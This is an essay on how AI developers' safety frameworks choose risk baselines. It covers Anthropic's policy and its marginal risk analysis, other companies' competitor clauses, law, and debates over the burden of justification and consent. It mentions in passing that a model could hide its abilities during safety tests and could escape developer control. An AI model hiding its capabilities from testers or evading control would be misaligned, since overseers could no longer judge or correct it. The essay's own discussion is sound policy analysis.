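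Comparing a new system with existing ones can raise or lower safety standards, depending on which existing systems are chosen. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Standards tend to rise under this principle because the baseline is good current practice. They can fall if AI companies compare themselves with their least careful competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

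### Anthropic's change of baseline

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. This was a limit on absolute risk, so a rival's carelessness didn't make it easier to meet.

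But there was always an exception, and Williams and colleagues describe how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It argued that its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to reduce it.

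Anthropic rewrote its policy around this problem in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

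Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from hard commitments, but pointed out that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

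Both have a point. A careful reader of the earlier versions could have found the warning about competitors, but version 2.2 opened with the promise to keep risks below acceptable levels. Someone deciding whether to work for Anthropic could reasonably have given that promise more weight than the exception.

### Two baselines in one policy

Anthropic's current policy uses both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline. The pre-AI baseline applies to new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the danger threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore can't stay below this threshold just because a rival released an equally helpful one in 2026.

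When Anthropic decides whether to go ahead despite high risks, it may use the post-AI baseline in a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower when we account for the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. The companies that create those other risks can avoid them, even if Anthropic can't.

This argument comes with extra duties. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to continue, it has to explain:

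- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, and how this affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or building more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report that contains it. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the decision and then inform the board and the Trust. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to justify a release by pointing to its rivals, but they don't set a level of industry-wide risk at which it must stop.

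Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A company crosses this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

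| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
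| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay if it has close rivals and even one of them is careless. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations.

These commitments became more relevant in November 2026. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and didn't consider Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, to have reached the threshold. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei wrote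 on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy allows such a pause whatever Anthropic's competitors do.

### What counts as "absolute"?

What a company calls absolute risk may also depend on a hypothetical comparison. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, defines marginal risk as the risk that the company's systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk there would be if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Absolute risk in this sense can be very different from the risk people actually face.

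Suppose there are five developers. Four of them each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a more careful one has a 0.5% chance, and these risks are independent. For the careful developer, the figures would be:

| Measure | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | 0.98⁴ × 0.005 | 0.46 points |
| "Absolute" risk if all five were like it | 1 − 0.995⁵ | 2.5% |
| Actual risk from all five | 1 − (0.98⁴ × 0.995) | 8.2% |

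The middle figure is useful because a company can't lower it by pointing to worse competitors. We can use it to judge whether people would be safe if every developer behaved like this one. But a reader who mistook it for the industry's total danger would underestimate that danger by more than two-thirds.

In that first report, from February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in all four categories it covered. It concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society, because continuing put it in a position to do various beneficial things. It reached a similar conclusion in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August report, Zvi approves of the company giving both absolute and marginal risk, but says it obviously can't be objective about whether its own work passes a cost-benefit test.

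Zvi also describes how Anthropic speeds up other developers. These developers train models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their research, and Anthropic's discoveries spread to them. Anthropic's success also attracts investment to the field. This makes a rival's current model an awkward baseline, because Anthropic's earlier work may have helped make that model as capable as it is. A comparison that removes only Anthropic's newest model leaves those earlier effects in place.

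Amodei, like Carlsmith, compares the industry with and without Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a careful company can improve its rivals' conduct by attracting their staff, because the rivals then adopt better practices to try to win those people back. On this comparison, any improvement in rivals' safeguards counts in Anthropic's favour and any acceleration of their research counts against it. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. His comparison covers more than a marginal risk analysis, but it is much harder to carry out because it requires estimating how the whole industry would have developed without Anthropic.

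### What other companies allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. These six were from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

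The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer provides some protection, but not much if that developer has hardly any. Under its current policy, Anthropic instead promises to maintain certain protections, such as filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. It makes no general promise that its safeguards will exceed a careless rival's by some margin.

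Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still allows weaker security for a model whose capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This security is mainly meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Preventing a theft achieves less if the thief can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

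Meta's test is the most purely counterfactual. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a particular threat scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If two companies release models that can each guide a terrorist through the same attack, neither model reaches the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear exactly how Meta applies the test.

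Microsoft considers how much a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon looks for a material advantage over public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". Those tools might include other AI models, in which case Amazon's baseline would rise whenever a competitor released a better one.

### Does a weaker safeguard really add nothing?

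A company that wants to lower its safeguards on these grounds has to show that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's protections are weaker, and that copying them wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues think all three are difficult to show. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't definitively say whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it knew far more about that model than about anyone else's. Developers also keep some of their protections secret, so competitors may underestimate them.

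Even with perfect information, a company that adopts a careless rival's weak safeguards may raise the total risk. Terrorists may not know that the rival's model would help them, or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. The risk of accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, depends on the number of users. If ten million people use the rival's chatbot and a company with twenty million other users adopts the same weak safeguards, the number of people exposed triples.

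The argument is even weaker for loss of control. If two models have the same small, independent chance of escaping their developers' control, releasing the second nearly doubles the risk, and if both escaped, they might make each other more dangerous. A rival's release can make it pointless to guard a specific piece of dangerous information, but it rarely makes a safeguard pointless when each additional system is a separate source of danger.

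### Baselines in law

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The law uses that term more broadly than Anthropic does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

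The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get publicly, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a large AI model that can do many different tasks). A developer can rely on this exclusion if its model repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. SB 53 therefore has something close to a pre-AI baseline for dangerous information, but without a fixed date, since a textbook published next year would count too. If somebody posted the chatbot's answer on a public website, it could become unclear whether the exclusion applies.

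The exclusion covers only information, so if a model itself carries out a cyberattack or evades control, the developer can't use the exclusion to argue that similar dangers already existed. The words "materially contribute" also suggest a test of causation rather than a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On an ordinary reading, a model could contribute to an attack even if another model would have worked just as well.

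In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, a developer can skip parts of a model's assessment, including outside evaluation, if the model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, which will usually be easier if the developer built it.

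This comparison with an existing model is less vulnerable to drift than a comparison with the latest rival. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must not know of other differences likely to increase the risk. A company couldn't use the rule to add one percentage point of risk ten times. But the rule depends on someone having judged the reference model correctly, and models already on the market in July 2025 didn't have to pass the Code's assessment.

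The Code is more lenient about security. Its security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, and the reason is much the same as the one Google DeepMind gives. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether European law lets companies use competitors as a baseline for other safety measures.

Companies could also face claims for damages after lowering their safeguards. Williams and colleagues imagine a man who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to give him fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the man would have become ill without working at that owner's mine, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable. In those places, an AI company couldn't count on escaping liability by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Claimants could also use its earlier safeguards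 as evidence that it had foreseen the danger.

### A fixed date and a counterfactual question

A pre-AI baseline is counterfactual, even though it uses a fixed date as a historical baseline does. In its footnote, Anthropic imagines what a team could do with only the AI models of 2023. A historical baseline would compare people's situation now with their situation in 2023. The two comparisons can give different answers because things other than AI have also changed since then.

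Suppose a terrorist group had a 2% chance of making a certain weapon in 2023. Cheaper laboratory equipment would have raised the chance to 3% by 2026 even if AI had not improved. Existing AI models raise it to 6%, and a new release raises it to 7%.

| Baseline | Calculation | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was in 2023 | 7% − 2% | 5 points |
| The world of 2026 with only 2023 AI (pre-AI) | 7% − 3% | 4 points |
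| The world of 2026 without the new release (post-AI) | 7% − 6% | 1 point |

The simple historical comparison gives 5 points, which wrongly includes the effect of cheaper equipment. The pre-AI baseline removes that effect, much as the causal historical account separates what a doctor does to her patient from what the disease does. But it doesn't show which company added the remaining 4 points.

Companies usually test what people can do with and without certain AI tools while keeping the rest of the world as it is, so these tests also aren't a full comparison with a world where AI development stopped in 2023. If AI has since helped scientists develop a vaccine against the weapon, both groups in the test live in a world with that vaccine. A full comparison would also remove the vaccine from the world where AI development stopped, so it might show AI development to be less dangerous than the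 test suggests.

The post-AI baseline is closer to the ordinary counterfactual account and has the same problem with preemption. But it can be stricter, because it includes only models that are already available. If a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model in two months, the first company to release one still adds risk on this baseline, but adds only two months of risk on the counterfactual account. Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to the counterfactual account in this respect, since it applied to rivals who were merely "on track" to pass a threshold.

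A limit on absolute risk is more like the non-comparative account of harm than the historical or counterfactual one, because a 10% chance of catastrophe exceeds a 1% limit whatever the risk was before or would have been otherwise. But whoever sets the limit has to decide how much danger is acceptable. If they decide this by asking how much danger people are entitled to be free from, the limit is a moralised baseline, and a company that sets its own limit is deciding what it owes to everyone else.

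## Who has to justify themselves under each baseline?

When a company decides for itself how much danger to impose on everyone else, the people in danger may want to hear its reasons. One argument for saying that it owes them reasons goes like this:

1. Anyone who harms other people owes them adequate reasons, and without such reasons we presume that the act was wrong.
2. To harm people is to leave them below the baseline.
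3. So anyone who leaves people below the baseline owes them adequate reasons.

This duty to give reasons is called the burden of justification. Two people can accept every step and still disagree about who bears it, because they start from different baselines.

### The same argument with four baselines

On the historical baseline, developers have to justify endangering people, if that counts as harming them. A government that imposes a pause does not have to justify itself to patients who miss a cure, since they have lost nothing they had. But it may have to justify itself to others, such as an engineer who loses her job because of the pause, since she is worse off than she was before.

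Andreessen's baseline is a world where AI progress continues and produces cures. Under this baseline, anyone who halts AI leaves some patients worse off than they would have been and has to justify that to them.

If the baseline is life without further AI progress, developers owe people reasons only if those people can expect to do worse with AI than without it. Suppose a woman's wellbeing will be 72 if AI development stops. If it continues, her wellbeing will be 90 if all goes well and zero if a catastrophe kills her. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe, continuing leaves her worse off on average when

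(1 − *p*) × 90 < 72, so *p* > 20%

| Chance of catastrophe | Her expected wellbeing if AI continues | If AI stops | Who leaves her worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5 | 72 | Those who stop it |
| 20% | 72 | 72 | Nobody |
| 50% | 45 | 72 | Those who continue it |

Bostrom's limit of 97% is much higher because a successful launch adds far more to people's lives in his model.

The table compares the same two futures whichever one we call the baseline, so Andreessen can't shift the burden of justification just by calling continued progress the baseline. He also has to show that the risk is low enough. But the acceptable risk can differ from person to person. If the woman is terminally ill and her wellbeing will be only 10 without AI, she does better on average if AI development continues, even at a 50% risk. At that risk, a government that stops development owes her a justification, and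 a company that continues it owes one to her healthy neighbour.

On a moralised baseline, who has to justify themselves depends on what people are owed, and the two sides disagree about that. Petersen's objection applies here, because if a moral theory settled the disagreement, we could also use it to work out who acts wrongly without mentioning harm.

Immerman raises a different problem for such baselines. A dog is about to attack a man's toddler, and he can stop it only by throwing a rock that injures it. He clearly harms the dog. But he does what he ought to do, so he hasn't harmed it if the baseline is how the dog would have fared had he done only what duty required. On that baseline, we have to hear his reasons before we can tell whether he harmed the dog, so we can't use harm to decide whether he owed any reasons.

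### Reasons, evidence and compensation

The father has to justify what he did, and he can, so having to justify an act does not mean that the act was wrong. Immerman points out that a police officer accused of harming someone can deny the harm by saying "I didn't do anything to him", or excuse it by saying that he was just doing what he was supposed to. An AI company denies harm when it says that a rival would have built the same system, and offers a justification when it says that its medicines will save more lives than it puts at risk.

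The burden of justification also differs from the burden of proof, which is the duty to supply evidence about a disputed fact. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses the argument if the evidence is inconclusive. Both burdens differ from a duty to compensate. Suppose firefighters knock down a man's shed to keep a fire from reaching a village. They owe him a justification, and saving the village is a very good one. If he says the wind had already turned, somebody has to establish which way it was blowing, and the firefighters are probably better placed to do so. Even if they were right about the wind, the village may owe him compensation for the shed.

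When a translator loses clients to an AI service, the service harms her on both the historical and the counterfactual account. But its owner can reply that customers are free to choose, and most people would say he owes her no compensation.

The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is poor. Suppose everyone agrees that a new model may carry at most a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1% and 20%. The developer can't release the model if it has to show that the risk is below 2%, but if the government has to show that the risk is above 2%, it can't stop the release.

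A developer may also owe people a justification without having harmed them. Rowe mentions an account on which we wrong someone by failing to treat her as a person to whom we owe justification. On this account, a woman who plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate wrongs the housemate even if the gun never fires.

### Who must show that the risk is small?

Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead starts to rise. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the odds, billions of lives are at stake, and the driver asked his passengers first. He admits that AI's potential benefits are also far greater than saving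 five minutes.

He concludes that developers must convincingly show that a system's risk is small before they release it. They would have to justify the danger and also supply the evidence about how large it is. Requiring them to supply the evidence is reasonable to the extent that they know their own systems better than anyone else does. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 would not have met that requirement. According to Häggström, the report concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without human help, but added that further research was needed.

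He also doubts that current tests could meet the demand for a truly dangerous system:

- Testers can't try every situation that a model will meet once the public uses it.
- A clever enough model could hide its abilities during the tests.
- The testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

If he is right, requiring proof before release amounts to a ban until somebody invents better tests. Häggström would accept that, because he thinks the companies should stop. But a strict rule would also block harmless systems. GPT-4 didn't cause a catastrophe, yet under that rule its users would have had to wait for evidence that perhaps nobody could provide.

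Bostrom denies that going without superintelligence is a risk-free baseline, because people would keep dying of ordinary causes and he expects other new technologies to pose a growing threat to humanity. He also lists ways a pause could do damage. Governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce it, countries might accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict, and if people called for a pause too early and no disaster followed, later warnings might be ignored.

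So people who want a pause have to justify themselves too, but this doesn't excuse the companies from doing so. The taxi driver would still need a good reason to jump the open bridge, even though his passengers would run some risk of an ordinary crash if he waited for it to close. The dangers of a world without superintelligence could give the companies a good reason to build it, but somebody would have to show that building it reduces the total danger.

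### Asking eight billion people

Doctors normally need a patient's informed consent before they operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that this gives a veto to one person who isn't an expert. Such a veto is workable in medicine because a patient who refuses an operation mostly affects her own life.

Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why informed consent is hard to extend to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, almost no such project can go ahead. If they don't, some people face consequences they never agreed to, and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call that informed consent. There is virtually no chance of everyone consenting to AI development. Even if each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agreed would be about e⁻⁸, or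 0.03%.

Häggström therefore settles for collective consent. In 2025 he wrote that this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and that no such elections had happened. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all, and he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Even an ideal American election would fall well short of that, because only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States.

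He has reason to insist on informed voters. A well-known defence of democracy, the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, depends on them. If each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is almost certain to be wrong. But consent isn't only a way of finding the right answer, since you may refuse the taxi driver's jump even if he judges gaps better than you do.

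AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, objects to the values of the people now making the decision. It cites researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Critch's figure is a guess, but voters have reason to want a say even if they doubt it, because even developers with ordinary values may accept more risk than the public would.

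A consent rule also has to specify what happens if people don't agree. A pause affects everyone too, including patients who would vote against it. If everyone can veto both building superintelligence and banning it, both can be blocked, and whatever was already happening continues. With majority voting, somebody still has to decide whether AI development stops or continues until the vote. That choice raises the same question as the choice of baseline, and consent can't settle it because it has to be made before anyone votes.

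### A ban and an audit

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. For now, the sponsors have to make the case for the ban, which fits Mill's harm principle because a ban restricts people's freedom. If Congress passed the act, people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to make the case for changing the law.

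The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, people would lose tools they already use, so the bill's sponsors would have to justify it to them even under the historical baseline.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, companies can keep building. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord gives the companies part of the burden of proof, because outsiders will check some of what they say about themselves. But the commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who finds that a company follows its own procedures hasn't shown that the remaining risk is small or justified.

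### The reversal test

People who want to stop AI may simply prefer the world they are used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls an irrational preference for the way things are "status quo bias" and cites several experiments that suggest it is common. In one, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

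Another experiment shows how much a baseline can affect people's choices. Researchers told their subjects that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. Some subjects chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain option. Others chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the other. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. The first group was comparing the results with everyone dying, and the second was comparing them with nobody dying.

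Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce a certain quantity, she has to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Few amounts are better than both, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. If she can't explain it, we have reason to suspect the bias. Their example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it with a safe technology, but hardly anyone wants to lower it.

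We can apply the test to AI by asking a critic whether she would like today's models to be less capable. If she says yes, she passes, because she isn't defending the status quo. If she says no, she has to explain why AI should stop at the level it happened to reach in late 2026. Bostrom and Ord accept risk as an answer if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. She can add that people can resume AI development after too long a pause, but can't undo extinction. This is a good answer if the pause would be temporary.

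The test is also less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote. The best level of AI is unlikely to be exactly today's, but it could plausibly lie somewhere between today's models and superintelligence, so a critic can consistently welcome a slightly better model and still oppose superintelligence. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they missed one way of answering it.

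Supporters of AI can fail the test too, because the status quo can mean the current pace of AI progress as well as the current level of AI. Someone who thinks that both faster and slower progress would be worse has to explain why competition between a few companies has produced the best pace.

In Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test, a poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, so people take a permanent treatment that offsets the loss. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that raising intelligence was a good idea all along.

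Suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and halves the pace of AI progress, and governments build new factories to restore it. When the old ones reopen, AI will advance faster than before the earthquake. Someone who wanted the new factories but wouldn't close them at that point should have favoured faster progress before the earthquake. The test doesn't apply to a critic who was glad of the slowdown, because she never wanted the new factories.

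Both versions are only about consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether morality limits what people may do to each other in pursuit of good consequences. So even a critic who fails the test can say that companies have no right to endanger people without asking them.

### Doing without "harm"

Bradley's proposal to drop the notion of harm from moral theory raises another problem for the argument. Johansson and Risberg report in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that he thinks our judgements about harm are "muddied by moralizing", because we are more likely to call an act harmful if we already think it wrong. If that is true of the AI dispute, using a baseline to decide who has to justify themselves may be circular. Someone who already disapproves of AI companies could say that they harm people, choose a baseline that supports this claim, and conclude that the companies have to justify themselves.

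Without the word "harm", we could still say how many people are likely to die if AI development continues and how many if it stops, who would cause those deaths, and who agreed to the risk. Tahzib similarly suggests comparing whole moral theories directly instead of theorising about concepts such as harm. But people would still disagree about whether killing someone needs more justification than failing to cure her, and they would need some way to tell the two apart.

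Johansson and Risberg think that Bradley gives up too soon. If moral disapproval distorts some of our judgements about harm, philosophers can set those judgements aside, which should make it easier to find a good account. On their own account, to harm someone is to affect her wellbeing negatively. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) also argues that the case against the concept is weak.

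But their defence of harm does little to support the argument from baseline to burden. Johansson and Risberg suspect that some events affect a person negatively because of what they cause, and others because of what would otherwise have happened. In that case, there may be no single baseline to use in the argument's second step. They also doubt that a correct account of harm would settle disputed moral questions, such as whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. If they are right, people would have to decide on other grounds how much justification AI companies owe.

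### Choosing a convenient baseline

Each side can also pick the baseline that puts the burden on its opponents. Norcross's view seems to allow this, since he thinks an act harms someone only relative to an alternative that the context supplies. Eggleston objects that Norcross could then truthfully call an act harmful one day and not harmful the next. Norcross replies in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that his account is meant to differ radically from the standard one, so its strangeness is no surprise.

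Johansson and Risberg have a more practical objection. A government either imposes a pause or doesn't, whoever is discussing it. If the pause is harmful in one conversation and harmless in another, the government can't use a rule against harming people to decide what to do.

One check is whether people keep their baseline when it is inconvenient. Someone who says a pause in AI development is murder because it delays cures should be just as angry with a company that drops a promising cancer project to build a better chatbot.

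But even someone who applies the ordinary counterfactual baseline consistently can blame the wrong person. In a case that Johansson and Risberg take from Erik Carlson, Batman can press one of four buttons. The first would leave him very well off, the second slightly less so, the third very badly off and the fourth even worse. If he presses the second, he would otherwise have pressed the first. If he presses the third, he would otherwise have pressed the fourth. On the counterfactual account, pressing the second button harms him and pressing the third doesn't.

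Suppose one AI company releases a model with very good safeguards but would otherwise have used slightly better ones. Another releases an equally capable model with hardly any safeguards but would otherwise have used none. If weaker safeguards leave people worse off in both cases, then on the counterfactual account only the more careful company has harmed anyone, so only it has to justify itself.

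Immerman avoids this result by requiring a neutral baseline, which is how people would have fared if the company had done nothing to them. If the careless company's release leaves people worse off than this baseline, it must justify itself to them, no matter how much worse its other plan was. A government that stops both companies must justify itself to any patients it leaves worse off than if it had done nothing. A company that closes its own lab doesn't have to justify itself to patients on this baseline, even if it was close to a cure.
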